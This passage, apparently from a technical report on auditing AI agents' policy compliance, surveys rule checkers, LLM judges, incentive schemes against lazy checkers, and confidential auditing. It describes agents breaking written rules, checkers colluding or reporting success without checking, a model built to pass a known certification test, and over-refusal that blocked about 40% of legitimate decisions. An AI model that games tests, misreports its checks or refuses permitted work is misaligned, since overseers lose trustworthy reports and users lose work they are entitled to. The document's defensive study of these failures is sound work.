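|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages by truck | Deliver package 2 before package 1 | 77–79% |
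| TextWorld | Prepare a meal | Examine an item in the step after taking it | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | Take measurements with a thermometer | Measure substance B's temperature before putting it in a box | 98–99% |

Several language models produced the logs by attempting the tasks after being told to follow the rules. The judges then had to find every violation. The restarting variant of TRAC used a language model only to assign the labels. The six models whose labelling accuracy appears above ranged from Qwen 2.5 7B, small enough to run on a single computer, to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each method 40 times and calculated its F1 score, which falls when a checker misses violations or raises false alarms.

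TRAC scored highest in all three environments, and with a small model as labeller it beat the largest models working as judges. Giving the judges examples of compliance and violation did not close the gap, and adding correct labels for every step did not reliably help. Because the judges still made mistakes with correct labels, their main problem seems to have been reasoning about order.

The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the researchers took their correct answers from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. They also wrote the formulas for TextWorld and ScienceWorld by hand, so if a formula did not quite match the English rule, a judge that read the rule sensibly would have lost points. Labelling is also not always easy. In IPC-Trucks, even the largest models got more than one label in five wrong.

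A separate experiment removed the labelling problem. The researchers generated lists of random observations, such as a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether each list satisfied a rule. Half of the lists did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple rule required event B to happen at some step after event A. The complex rule allowed 16 sequences of events.

With the simple rule, smaller models became less accurate once A and B were about 10 steps apart, and at longer distances they did little better than guessing. Leading models stayed accurate up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell when the rule was complex. Increasing the number of rules from 1 to 20 reduced accuracy too, mainly for small models or complex rules. Stating the rule more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably improve accuracy.

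The approval rule is about as simple as "A, then later B", so these results do not suggest that a leading model would misjudge invoice 117 considered alone. A month's log is harder to judge because hundreds of entries may separate an approval from its payment, and every large invoice adds another case. The models tested also had to answer without tools, and newer models now exist. A model that can write and run a short program might avoid most of these errors, but the auditor could then inspect that program and use it as the checker instead of the model.

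### VIGIL: a logic solver that assumes a complete record

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of program, an *SMT solver*, to decide whether an agent followed its rules. An SMT solver determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. VIGIL turns the record into a list of facts and the policy into a list of requirements, then runs the solver on both. If the facts contradict the requirements, the agent broke the policy.

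VIGIL's rule language can link two events by a shared value, which LTL cannot do. The approval rule would look roughly like this:

prec(*pay* with invoice = *x*, *approve* with invoice = *x*).

"Prec" (precedence) means that an event of the first type is allowed only after a matching event of the second type. Each side can use *x* only once, so *x* would have to combine the invoice number and its full amount. If the manager approved $2,400 by mistake, the facts would include a payment with *x* = (117, $12,400) and an approval with *x* = (117, $2,400). No earlier approval has the same *x* as the payment, so the solver finds a contradiction and identifies the payment as its source.

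When Li and colleagues removed the values inside each event, such as file names and targets, the share of violations that VIGIL found fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

VIGIL treats anything absent from the record as something that did not happen, which logicians call a *closed-world assumption*. Li and colleagues say this is sound only if the record is complete. The assumption suits their setting, in which a trusted program records every tool call and VIGIL can block an action before it takes effect. On a log damaged by a storage fault, it would turn every lost approval into a violation. VIGIL has no verdict for this case, because it can return only "safe" or "unsafe". It marks as unsupported any parts of a policy that it cannot connect to the record, though, and an auditor should treat those parts as unchecked. Before using VIGIL in an audit, the firm would have to establish that the record is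 complete for the period and event types in question.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs by real agents, of which 72 broke a written rule and 80 did not:

| Checker | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 | 5 |
| AgentSpec, which checks one action at a time | 34 | 12 |
| Progent, which allows only listed actions | 40 | 47 |

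On AgentDojo, a test collection where a single action usually reveals the violation, the LLM judge did almost as well as VIGIL, finding 297 violations with 34 false alarms against VIGIL's 298 and 35. The solver's advantage therefore seems to come from rules that link several events.

An auditor would still have to review VIGIL's alarms. If 50 out of 1,000 runs broke a rule, VIGIL would catch about 48 of them at these rates, but it would also flag about 95 of the 950 good runs, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. In a trial on 216 runs that used agent instructions published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, 34 of its 44 alarms were correct. In one of these runs, the instructions required the agent to stop if a program was out of date, but the agent carried on after the version check failed. This broke a precedence rule much like the one about invoices.

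VIGIL's mistakes came from the record and from the translation of the policy. In two runs, the solver reasoned correctly from incomplete or wrong input. In one, a script created an archive and then deleted the original file without the integrity check that the policy required in between. The script did both steps internally, so neither appeared in the record. In the other, a rule restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model that translates policies for VIGIL dropped the word "bulk", and VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

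The test also excluded runs if the rule was ambiguous or the record lacked the evidence needed to apply it. The results therefore show how VIGIL performs when a definite answer exists, but not how it performs when an auditor should answer "undecidable".

### Policies that resist formal rules

Suppose the policy also tells the purchasing agent to "treat suppliers fairly". The customer can turn parts of this into exact rules, and whoever writes the rules also decides whose interests they protect. The rules might require the agent to pay invoices with the same terms within the same number of days and to answer each complaint within a week. A company could obey both rules and still be unfair, for example by answering every small supplier's complaint on time with the same refusal. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* warns of this "Formalism Trap", in which formal definitions fail to capture a social concept.

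Some rules are vague in only one place. One example rule in that paper requires an agent to warmly greet a customer and give its identification number before discussing anything else. Deciding whether a greeting is warm requires judgement, but the order is exact. A person or a language model can label the greeting, and a program can check that it came first. The judgement then affects only one label, which a second person can review.

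Other rules depend on a whole conversation. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, counted 43 requirements in a simulated airline's customer service policy and found that 29 depend on the conversation or on information the agent looked up earlier. For example, the customer must explicitly confirm a booking after seeing a full summary. A program that receives only the booking order cannot check this, and a search for words like "yes" fails when the customer phrases the answer differently.

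Their checker is a language model that reads the policy and the conversation before each action that would change a booking. It marks each requirement on a list as met or not met, then allows or blocks the action. This is prevention rather than an audit, but the judgement is similar. In 24 of the 50 test tasks, the correct response was to refuse the customer's request. Without the checker, agents built on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused correctly in all four attempts on 18, 23 and 18 of these tasks, respectively. With the checker, each did so on all 24.

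A simpler version of the checker, which had the policy but no list of requirements, needed the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from it, none of 104 attempts at tasks that required a change succeeded, compared with 26% when it could read the conversation.

In the tasks that called for refusal, the main version still allowed 1 of 4 attempted changes by the Claude agent and 1 of 19 by the Gemini agent. Some of these attempts may have been harmless, since the researchers classified them by task. The checker and the agent also used the same model, so they may make the same mistakes. Kang and colleagues say that their method improves compliance but does not guarantee it. They also point out that when a formal checker proves that a record satisfies a formula, it does not prove that the formula matches the policy. VIGIL's missing "bulk" is an example.

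The airline's rules were still much more definite than "treat suppliers fairly". A test of fairness judgements would need an agreed set of correct answers, and people may not agree on one. Unlike a formula, a human or LLM checker can notice a kind of unfairness that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. But the customer loses the guarantee that anyone who reruns the check will get the same verdict. A low error rate on past cases is also weaker evidence about a new case than a proof is.

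The audit firm can limit this loss by reporting exact rules and judgements separately. For the fairness clause, it could have two people independently assess the same cases and cite the entries they relied on, then publish how often they agreed. They should also be able to answer "undecidable" when two reasonable readings of the policy lead to different verdicts. The customer would then have to write the reading it meant into the policy before the next audit period, because a better log would not settle such a case.

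## Safeguards against a checker that accepts what it is given

When a checker approves a bad payment, it may not have examined the case, or it may have examined it carefully and believed false evidence. Penalties and surprise tests can make a lazy checker examine cases, but a careful checker that was misled needs more reliable evidence.

A checker has little temptation to skip cases when a program matches invoices with approvals, because each case takes almost no effort. The temptation grows when people have to read the evidence themselves. For example, the purchasing company might also let managers approve invoices by email, so that the audit firm's staff must read the messages behind each large invoice to find out whether anyone approved it.

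### When checking pays

Let *c* be what the audit firm spends on reading one case. The customer inserts *planted violations*, cases that it knows break the rule, without telling the firm which they are. They make up a share *s* of all cases, and the contract charges the firm *L* for each one it misses. By skipping a case, the firm saves *c* but loses *L* with probability *s*, so checking pays when

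*sL* > *c*.

If reading a case costs $40 and missing a plant costs $5,000, *s* must exceed 40/5,000, or 0.8%. In a batch of 1,000 cases, a firm would spend $40,000 to read everything, and would lose the same amount if it read nothing and missed eight plants.

Even a careful reader misses some violations. If it misses a share *m* of them, checking prevents only part of the loss, and the condition becomes *s*(1 − *m*)*L* > *c*. With *m* = 5%, the minimum share of plants rises to 0.84%. The firm will also want a fee that covers these misses, because with 20 plants it should expect to miss one and pay $5,000.

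The condition must hold for every kind of case the firm can tell apart. If the customer plants violations only among invoices from new suppliers, the firm can read those and skip the rest.

### The verifier's dilemma

Without plants, skipping a case costs the firm money only if the case contains a real violation that is later discovered. Let *v* be the share of cases with real violations and *w* the chance that a missed violation is discovered. Checking saves the firm money on average when *wvL* > *c*. If one case in 1,000 contains a violation and half of missed violations are discovered, skipping a case costs the firm an average of 0.5 × 0.001 × $5,000 = $2.50, while reading it costs $40.

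A penalty above $80,000 would make reading worthwhile at that violation rate. But if the company knows the firm now reads everything, it has reason to break the rule even less often, and the incentive to read disappears again. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) analyses this cycle, called the *verifier's dilemma*, for blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central operator. If checking deters all cheating, checkers have nothing to find and can save money by reporting success without looking. Once they do, cheating becomes worthwhile again.

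Zhao, Chen and Zhou prove that no scheme of payments can keep the auditee always honest and the checker always checking if reports are yes-or-no, honest work always passes and checking costs something. Under those conditions, one of them could always gain by changing its behaviour. Fines can at best produce a mixture in which the auditee sometimes cheats and the checker sometimes checks. For example, if a check costs $40, the fine for missing a violation is $5,000 and every missed violation comes to light, the checker does equally well by checking or skipping when 0.8% of cases break the rule. A larger fine lowers that percentage but never brings it to zero.

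The proof assumes that checkers care only about their payoffs. Many auditors would do the work anyway, and Zhao and colleagues accept that people may perform very cheap checks even when skipping them would pay slightly better. The temptation to skip is greater when a $40 reading has to be repeated a thousand times. Planted violations remove the dilemma because they give the firm something to find however honest the company is.

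### What ten plants can tell the customer

Suppose the customer plants ten violations. An honest firm reads every case but misses 5% of the violations. Another firm reads equally well but skips a fifth of the cases, so it misses each plant with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. For a firm with miss probability *p*, the chance of missing two or more of the ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹.

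| Plants missed, of ten | Firm that reads every case | Firm that skips a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 6.4% |
| Exactly one | 31.5% | 20.3% |
| Two or more | 8.6% | 73.3% |

The honest firm is about one and a half times as likely as the skipping firm to miss exactly one plant, so a single miss is slight evidence that the firm did its job. Two or more misses are clear evidence of skipping.

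Even so, a customer should not dismiss a firm for one bad month, because an honest firm given this test every month would have a 66% chance of missing two or more plants in at least one month of the year. Pooling the results of five months, or 50 plants, works better. The honest firm would miss seven or more only 1.2% of the time, and the skipping firm would do so 97% of the time. These figures assume that the plants are equally hard and that misses are independent. Misses would not be independent if, for example, one tired employee read half the plants.

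### Making a plant look like a real case

A firm that can recognise plants will read those and skip everything else. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of them at a glance. Among the cases it does not recognise, the share of plants is

*s*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *sr*),

and this is the share that must exceed 0.8%. If the firm recognises nine plants in ten, the customer needs plants in about 7.5% of cases instead of 0.8%.

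Round amounts, unfamiliar suppliers or arrival in a single batch can reveal which cases are planted. The safest way to make a planted case is to take a genuine one from an earlier month, change the dates and remove the approval email. Other records have to match, so whoever supplies each record must cooperate. For example, a made-up payment would stand out if it had no line on the bank statement. The company must not know which cases are planted, because it could warn the firm.

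The customer should also publish a commitment to its list of planted violations before the firm starts, and reveal the list after the verdict. Otherwise the company could dismiss a real violation as a test, or the customer could claim afterwards that the firm had missed a planted one.

Some of the inserted cases should follow the rule. A firm that calls everything a violation would find every planted violation, and only compliant cases would expose it. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for software that audits AI in mobile networks. The testers would train one AI agent to reach its answers through a shortcut and build another to follow the network's rules. They would know the correct verdict on each agent in advance, so they could count how often the software returned it.

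Plants measure only the faults that somebody thought of planting. A firm may find every missing approval and still overlook a forged one.

### Commit-then-open checking

Instead of testing a few cases with known answers, a customer can ask for evidence that the checker worked on all of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, do this for networks in which strangers' computers run language models for paying users. The computer that answers a user is the auditee, since it may save money by running a smaller model. The procedure goes like this:

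1. The answering computer records the intermediate numbers that its model calculated and commits to them by publishing the root of a hash tree.
2. A public random draw selects several other computers as checkers. Each runs the same model on the finished text and publishes a root for its own numbers before it receives the answering computer's.
3. Each checker compares the two sets of numbers and commits to a verdict.
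4. Another random draw selects positions in the calculation. Each checker reveals its verdict and its numbers at those positions, with proofs that the numbers belong to the root it published.
5. A program on a blockchain compares the revealed numbers. If most checkers accept the answer, it stands. If most reject it and their numbers agree with one another, the rejection stands. Checkers whose numbers are inconsistent can lose a deposit.

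A lazy checker cannot change its numbers at step 4, because it committed to them before learning which ones it would have to show. If a fraction α of its numbers is wrong, the chance that *n* random positions all look right is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. A checker that invented a tenth of its numbers would pass a test of 44 random positions less than 1% of the time.

Checking is much faster than answering, because a model writes its answer one word-piece at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking uses about 1% of the resources of the original run. In their timings for a model with 7 billion parameters, however, checking and its blockchain steps took 3.5% of the total time. The check must also allow for small differences in results between chips. In their tests, honest reruns on different hardware gave similar results, while a compressed version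 of the model gave clearly different ones.

The method works only if the check produces something hard to guess. If the result were a one-word verdict, a lazy firm would guess "compliant" and usually be right. The audit firm would therefore have to note, for every invoice, which email contains the approval, who sent it, when, and for what amount. It would publish a hash of the full list together with a random number, and the customer would then choose 44 invoices and ask for the notes.

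*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies sealed commitments to votes on whether a model's reasoning is sound. Programs, language models and human experts all commit to their votes before anyone reveals one. The paper claims correct results with up to 30% of participants dishonest, but it reports an accuracy of only 72.4% on its test cases. Sealing the votes prevents copying, but voters can still guess a yes-or-no answer, and honest voters can still make the same mistake.

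Collusion is the main weakness of commit-then-open checking. If 30% of a large network's checkers are dishonest, they form a majority on 16% of randomly drawn committees of five and 1.7% of committees of 25. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that most checkers in the network are honest, but not that every committee has an honest majority, and they let a computer appeal to a larger committee if its answer is rejected. If the larger committee accepts the answer, the original checkers who voted against it lose their deposits. If it also rejects the answer, the computer pays for the extra round.

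This appeal corrects only wrongful rejections, because a cheater has no reason to appeal when a corrupt committee accepts a bad answer. Wang and colleagues reply that a single honest checker could submit a cryptographic proof of the error, but they also describe such proofs as impractically slow for large language models. Colluding checkers can save work even when the answer is right. One does the calculation and privately sends the numbers to the others, so the customer pays for several checks but gets one.

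### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* pays checkers based on how their reports compare, so it can work when nobody knows the right answer. The simplest version pays two checkers whenever they agree. This fails when violations are rare, because both checkers can write "compliant" every time and still be paid. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine peer prediction with planted cases, whose frequency all checkers know.

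An invented example shows the effect. Two audit firms read the same cases, of which 10% are planted violations and the rest are compliant. Each firm earns $50 when they agree and loses $500 when they disagree, and reading a case costs $40. If the other firm is honest and accurate, the average result per case is:

| What the firm does | Payment on the 90% | Payment on the 10% | Average after costs |
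|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports what it finds | $50 | $50 | $10 |
| Says "compliant" without reading | $50 | –$500 | –$5 |
| Says "violation" without reading | –$500 | $50 | –$445 |

Zhao and colleagues set a general requirement that honest checking must at least cover its cost, while a false report, or any report made without checking, must not earn anything on average. They prove that suitable payments exist in all but degenerate cases, even when checkers sometimes make mistakes. Their method also tolerates a small, unknown rate of real cheating, which can make some older payment formulas unstable. One earlier design is also flawed because it pays the full reward to a checker that reverses every answer.

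These results rely on strong assumptions. The other checkers must be honest, the planting rate must be public, and each checker's errors must be independent of the others' given the true answer. If two firms run the same model, they may agree on the same wrong answer and both get paid. A firm that finds a violation everyone else missed would lose $500 for reporting it.

Two firms that agree to write "compliant" on every case also do well, since each makes $50 per case without doing any work, five times the honest profit. Zhao and colleagues look for payments under which honesty still pays when a limited share of checkers lie or collude. They find that this works best when payments are small overall and the gap between honest and dishonest earnings is wide. By that standard, the $500 penalty in the example is too large, because one hostile firm could ruin an honest one by disagreeing with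 it.

A customer that planted the cases knows the correct answers and can mark the checker's answers against them. This also defeats the agreement to write "compliant". Peer prediction is more useful where no participant can be trusted to hold the answers, as on a blockchain. An ordinary customer can still learn from disagreements between two firms by sending the disputed cases to a third.

### Random re-checks

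In a *re-check*, a second reviewer repeats a random sample of finished cases. It deters the first reviewer from skipping the reading only if it compares more than verdicts. Suppose the second reviewer repeats 10% of cases, and one case in 1,000 contains a violation. If the re-check compares only verdicts, a first reviewer who writes "compliant" without reading a case has a 0.1 × 0.001 chance of being caught on it. If the penalty is $5,000, the expected penalty is $0.50 per case, which is too small to deter skipping when reading a case costs $40.

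If the second reviewer also compares the notes on which email contained the approval, the re-check exposes an invented note whether or not the case breaks the rule. The expected penalty rises to 0.1 × $5,000 = $500, and a re-check rate just above 0.8% would be enough. The Gujarat back-checks had this advantage because they compared pollution readings, not just pass-or-fail verdicts.

The customer should draw the sample only after the first reviewer has handed in its notes, and the second reviewer should not see those notes until it has finished its own review. Both reviewers need the same records, so the payments firm must keep the emails until the re-check is over. Someone also has to make sure that the second reviewer does the work, which the customer can do by putting a few planted items into the re-check sample.

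Two firms that regularly re-check each other can agree to copy each other's notes. Choosing the second reviewer at random from a larger group makes such an agreement harder to arrange, though in a small profession the firms may all know one another. Even without collusion, a second reviewer who overlooks the same things as the first will confirm the first one's mistakes.

### When a tool returns a wrong answer

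None of these incentives helps if every reviewer reads the same false record. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested what AI agents do when their tools return false results. The agents used software tools to answer questions about small data tables, a task close to a checker's job. In one example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. The tool gives no error message, and the correct original table remains available.

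On 118 tasks, the researchers ran a GPT model in three agent frameworks, with sound tool results and with one result altered:

| Agent framework | Correct with sound results | Correct with an altered result |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% |

The true effect of an altered result is probably larger, because in 14% to 26% of the runs in the right-hand column, the agent used a tool that the experiment did not alter and so never received an altered result.

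Checking whether a number looks plausible would have missed many of these faults. One altered result assigned the correct figure, −0.145, to the control group instead of the treatment group. An agent found the right answer only by going back to the original rows. An auditor would face the same problem if a report listed the correct amount for invoice 117 next to the approval for invoice 118.

With another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that made one attempt answered 89% of the altered tasks correctly, and agents that ran each task twice and kept the second answer got all of them right. Retrying helped only because the second attempt could read unaltered data, as the software had altered just the first suitable tool result.

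Tao and Yin then controlled the evidence directly in 24 tasks on public tables. Agents that had started from false evidence either restarted the task or reviewed their earlier work. With sound data, 48 of 48 restarts and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer. When the new data contained the same fault, none of the 96 did. Success depended on whether the agent reached a correct source, and the choice between restarting and reviewing made almost no difference.

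In 101 of the 1,572 runs where the fault could recur, an agent checked and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had also returned altered data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered result, though it may not have contained enough information to correct the mistake.

The tables had at most a dozen rows, and the researchers designed the faults, so these rates may not apply to real audits. The controlled comparison is more informative than the rates. Rereading a faulty source does not independently verify what it contains.

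### A program and a language model checking the same decisions

A more reliable checker does not remove the problem either. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a team of AI agents making decisions that had to meet several requirements, such as whether to grant access to a computer system. One agent read the user's request and recorded each requirement as an exact quotation from it and a condition that a program could test. Ordinary code signed this list. After the other agents had made the decision, a program tested the decision against every condition. A language model also judged the decision against the list, but its verdict did not affect the result.

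In the main experiment, built on the small model Qwen3-8B, 61 of the compared decisions broke a requirement. The program caught 78.7% of them and the language model caught 59.0%. On 28 decisions that met every requirement, the language model's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the program's.

The program's advantage may not extend to better models. In runs with gpt-oss-20b, only four decisions broke a requirement, and the two checkers caught the same number. The requirements were also conditions on numerical settings, which, like rules about the order of events, are well suited to a program.

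The program tested every condition correctly, so the violations it missed came from errors in the list. The agent that read the request had correctly captured only about 81% of the requirements the experiment focused on. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no violating decision got through. The system also refused to make any decision in about 40% of ordinary runs, whichever list it used, so part of its safety came from not deciding.

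Chen and colleagues found that signing the list prevented later changes, but that false information introduced before signing produced a wrong list with a valid signature. Their code kept only requirements whose quotations appeared word for word in the request, which blocks invented requirements but not missing or misread ones. Further checks before signing stopped the false lists in their tests, but also rejected between 11% and 46% of legitimate requests.

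An audit firm would make a similar mistake if it asked the company to summarise the payment policy and then wrote its test program from the summary. Even if the program had no errors, the firm could fail to test half of the policy because the summary left it out.

### Recomputing from source records

The audit firm should therefore work from the earliest record it can get and repeat each step that matters. For invoice 117, it should take the amount from the supplier's invoice, the approval from the gateway log and the payment from the bank statement. It should read the policy itself. A monthly report in which the company has already matched approvals to payments can help the firm find the relevant records, but it is not evidence that the matches are right.

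A source counts as separate only if the suspected fault could not have affected it. If the gateway and the company's report take the invoice amount from the same scanning software, comparing them will not reveal a scanning error. The firm would need the original invoice from the supplier.

If recomputing everything costs too much, the firm can recompute a random sample and every case close to a limit, and state which cases it covered.

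### Keeping unverified statements marked

Some facts have no better source than the company. Suppose it says that a manager approved one invoice by telephone during an outage. The reviewer writes "approved by phone, according to the company", and a colleague shortens this to "approved by phone". The final table lists the invoice as "approved", which makes the company's statement look like a finding even though nobody lied.

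*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that AI-written summaries and notes often drop the fact that a claim is unverified, and that AI reviewers then tend to approve more risky actions. Telling the reviewers to reject unverified claims did not reliably fix this, because some models still approved them and others began to refuse legitimate requests.

Hu recommends storing the status as a separate piece of data attached to the claim, which the reviewer reads directly. Nobody tested a complete system of this kind in that work, but an audit firm can adopt the idea with an ordinary table:

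| Statement | Source | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approved the invoice by phone | Company's email to the auditor | Unverified | Phone company's call record and the manager's signed statement |
| Agent paid $12,400 on invoice 117 | Bank statement | Verified | – |

Only someone who has seen the evidence in the last column should be able to change "unverified" to "verified", and the table should record who made the change. A summary must copy the status along with the statement. Naming the source is not enough, because a later reader may take "according to the company" as a reason to believe the claim.

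### Withholding the auditee's own account

An auditee's explanation can change what the checker looks for. *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, a system by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), keeps that explanation from the component that writes the acceptance tests. This component sees the task and a description of the files before the work began. It does not see the agent's log, report or finished files, so the agent cannot replace the task with an easier one, such as passing the tests supplied with the original task. Other components then run the new tests on the finished work.

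Sun and colleagues used the system to choose among five attempts at each of 89 computing tasks. For 36 tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and the system ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of them. A method that only read the record of each attempt did so on 24 with the same model, and on about 28 in its best published version. A tie for first place counted as correct if any of the tied attempts was successful, which favours a system that sorts attempts into a few grades over one that gives precise scores.

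In one case, Agent-as-a-Verifier found a fault that the benchmark's own tests had missed. The task was to write a fast program for a matrix calculation whose result had to satisfy a stated equation. The program passed the official tests, which checked only one matrix of each size. The system tried 4,083 inputs, found a two-by-two matrix for which the equation failed, and saved it so that anyone could repeat the test.

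The system still made mistakes that withholding cannot fix. On two tasks, it approved a failed attempt because some of its tests used files the agent had left behind as the standard of correctness. On two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only successful attempt. The same model also played every role, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both the tests and the review of their results. When the system ran alongside an agent, the work took roughly ten times as long.

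Tao and Yin's results give only weak support for hiding an earlier answer from a second reviewer. Automatic scoring marked 90% of the altered tasks correct for agents that were given the first answer and told to verify it, and 100% for agents that started afresh. But when people graded 20 of the tasks, both groups scored 100%.

The company may know something that no log contains, so the audit firm should read the company's explanation, but only after it has written its tests from the policy, applied them to the source records and noted its findings. It should then try to verify each new claim in the explanation.

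### Saying what nobody checked

Agent-as-a-Verifier gives a finished task one of five verdicts: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. "Partial" means that every test the system could run succeeded, but it had no way to run at least one necessary test. A crash, a timeout or an unreadable result never counts in the auditee's favour. A task cannot pass on the agent's log alone, so the system must test at least part of the finished work. On two of the 36 tasks, the system could not run the decisive tests and marked every attempt as unverified.

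An audit firm can report on March in the same way. If the company paid 60 invoices above $10,000, the verdict might include this table:

| Result | Invoices | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 51 | The firm matched the supplier's invoice, the approval and the bank payment |
| Unverified | 4 | Only the company says that a manager approved them |
| Undecidable | 2 | The approval log has a gap at the relevant time |
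| Not checked | 3 | The firm could not open the email archive before the deadline |

The three unchecked invoices have their own row because the firm needs only more time to check them. The overall verdict is undecidable. If the firm had reported only that it found no violation, the customer would probably have assumed it had checked all 60.

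## Checking records that must stay confidential

The audit firm could check the March payments because everyone let it read the invoices, the gateway log and the bank statement. Many auditees would not allow that. The gateway log also contains other customers' payments, and an AI developer may refuse to hand over its model's weights, its code or its users' conversations. The auditor may also need to keep its test questions secret, because they lose their value once the developer has seen them.

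If the auditee runs the check itself, the requester cannot verify the result. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) gives the example of hospitals issuing their own certificates, which would inspire little public confidence. A confidentiality agreement with an outside audit firm is often enough. If the auditee will not trust any outsider with its data, three kinds of technology can check the data without revealing it.

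### Secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts the memory it uses. The machine's owner can switch it off but should not be able to see or change what happens inside. Attestation lets an outsider confirm which program is running in the enclave. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. The program can add its own data, such as a result, to what the chip signs. The outsider compares the hash with that of a published program and checks the signature with the chip maker's public key.

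With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditee does the computation on its own machine and sends a proof that the result is right. The two sides first write the claim as

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *x* is the public input, *w* is the secret input (the "witness") and *y* is the public result. *C* is a *circuit*, which is the whole check broken down into additions and multiplications. For the invoices, *x* could be the payments firm's commitment to its March log, and *w* the log together with the random number used in the commitment. The circuit would recompute the commitment and look for an approval before each large payment. From a valid proof, the customer learns that the committed log passes the check and nothing else about it.

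Neural networks are awkward to express this way because some of their steps are neither addition nor multiplication. *Show Me You Comply* describes the usual solution, which is to prove that each such step's input and output appear together in a table of correct pairs.

*Multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring*, describe one method, which splits each number into random pieces. Suppose three computers have to add 117 and 60 without any of them learning either number. All sums are remainders after division by 256:

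| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of 117 | 200 | 45 | 128 | 117 |
| Pieces of 60 | 10 | 250 | 56 | 60 |
| Each computer's own total | 210 | 39 | 184 | 177 |

The pieces held by any two computers reveal nothing about 117 or 60, but the three totals together give the right answer. Multiplications and comparisons take more work because the computers have to exchange messages.

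| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Encrypted data and a program with a known hash | The program's output and an attestation | The recipient learns the output, and the machine's owner should learn nothing about the data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A public claim and the auditee's secret data | A proof | The checker learns that the claim is true |
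| Multi-party computation | Each party's private data and an agreed calculation | The result | The agreed recipients learn the result, and nobody sees another party's data |

### Attestable Audits, from the model to the user

*Attestable Audits* uses secure hardware to test a language model when the developer will not reveal the model and the auditor will not reveal the tests. The auditor writes the tests, but an enclave runs them:

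1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip attests to the image and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor verify this attestation. Each then encrypts its files, the model and the tests, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes the files, then runs the tests in a sandbox so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave's software.
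5. The enclave sends a single overall score to a public log, with an attestation linking the score to the hashes of the model and the tests. Then it shuts down.
6. When somebody wants to use the model, a new enclave fetches the attestations from the log and loads the model. It stops if the model's hash is not the one in the log. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with an attestation that links the model, prompt, answer and score.

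The user can check the last attestation against the public log. If the answer is harmful, the user can also show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Large models may first need to be compressed inside an enclave, which attests to the hashes of both the original and the compressed copy. The auditor can then test the copy while users talk to the original, but strictly speaking, the score applies only to the copy.

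The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests through Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. The enclave and the ordinary processor ran a compressed copy of the model, and the graphics processor ran the model at higher precision.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
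| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the listed prices, running the benchmarks in the prototype's enclaves cost about 48 times as much as running them on a graphics processor. The paper puts this at 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ordinary processor in its table. Using the enclave roughly doubled the price, and most of the remaining difference arose because the enclaves had no graphics processor. The researchers expect newer graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the cost to about 5 times, but they have not built a version that uses them.

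Everyone involved must trust the chip maker, which in the prototype is Amazon. The paper cites several published attacks on secure hardware, including one that interferes with how a chip addresses its memory. An auditor could repeat the test on several makers' chips so that readers can choose which attestation to believe, but each extra chip is another place the model or the tests could leak from.

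Somebody also has to review the enclave's software closely. In the paper's pseudocode for the audit, the data the chip signs includes the hashes of the model and the tests but not the score, although according to the text the attestation covers the score. This is probably a slip, but if a programmer copied it, the machine's owner could change the score on its way to the log without invalidating the signature.

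### Why the model must be fixed before the tests are revealed

An attestation can be valid even if the developer built the model to pass one particular test. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, demonstrated this for schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy. The vulnerable schemes work roughly like this:

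1. The auditor shows the test data to the developer.
2. The developer commits to a model and its training data.
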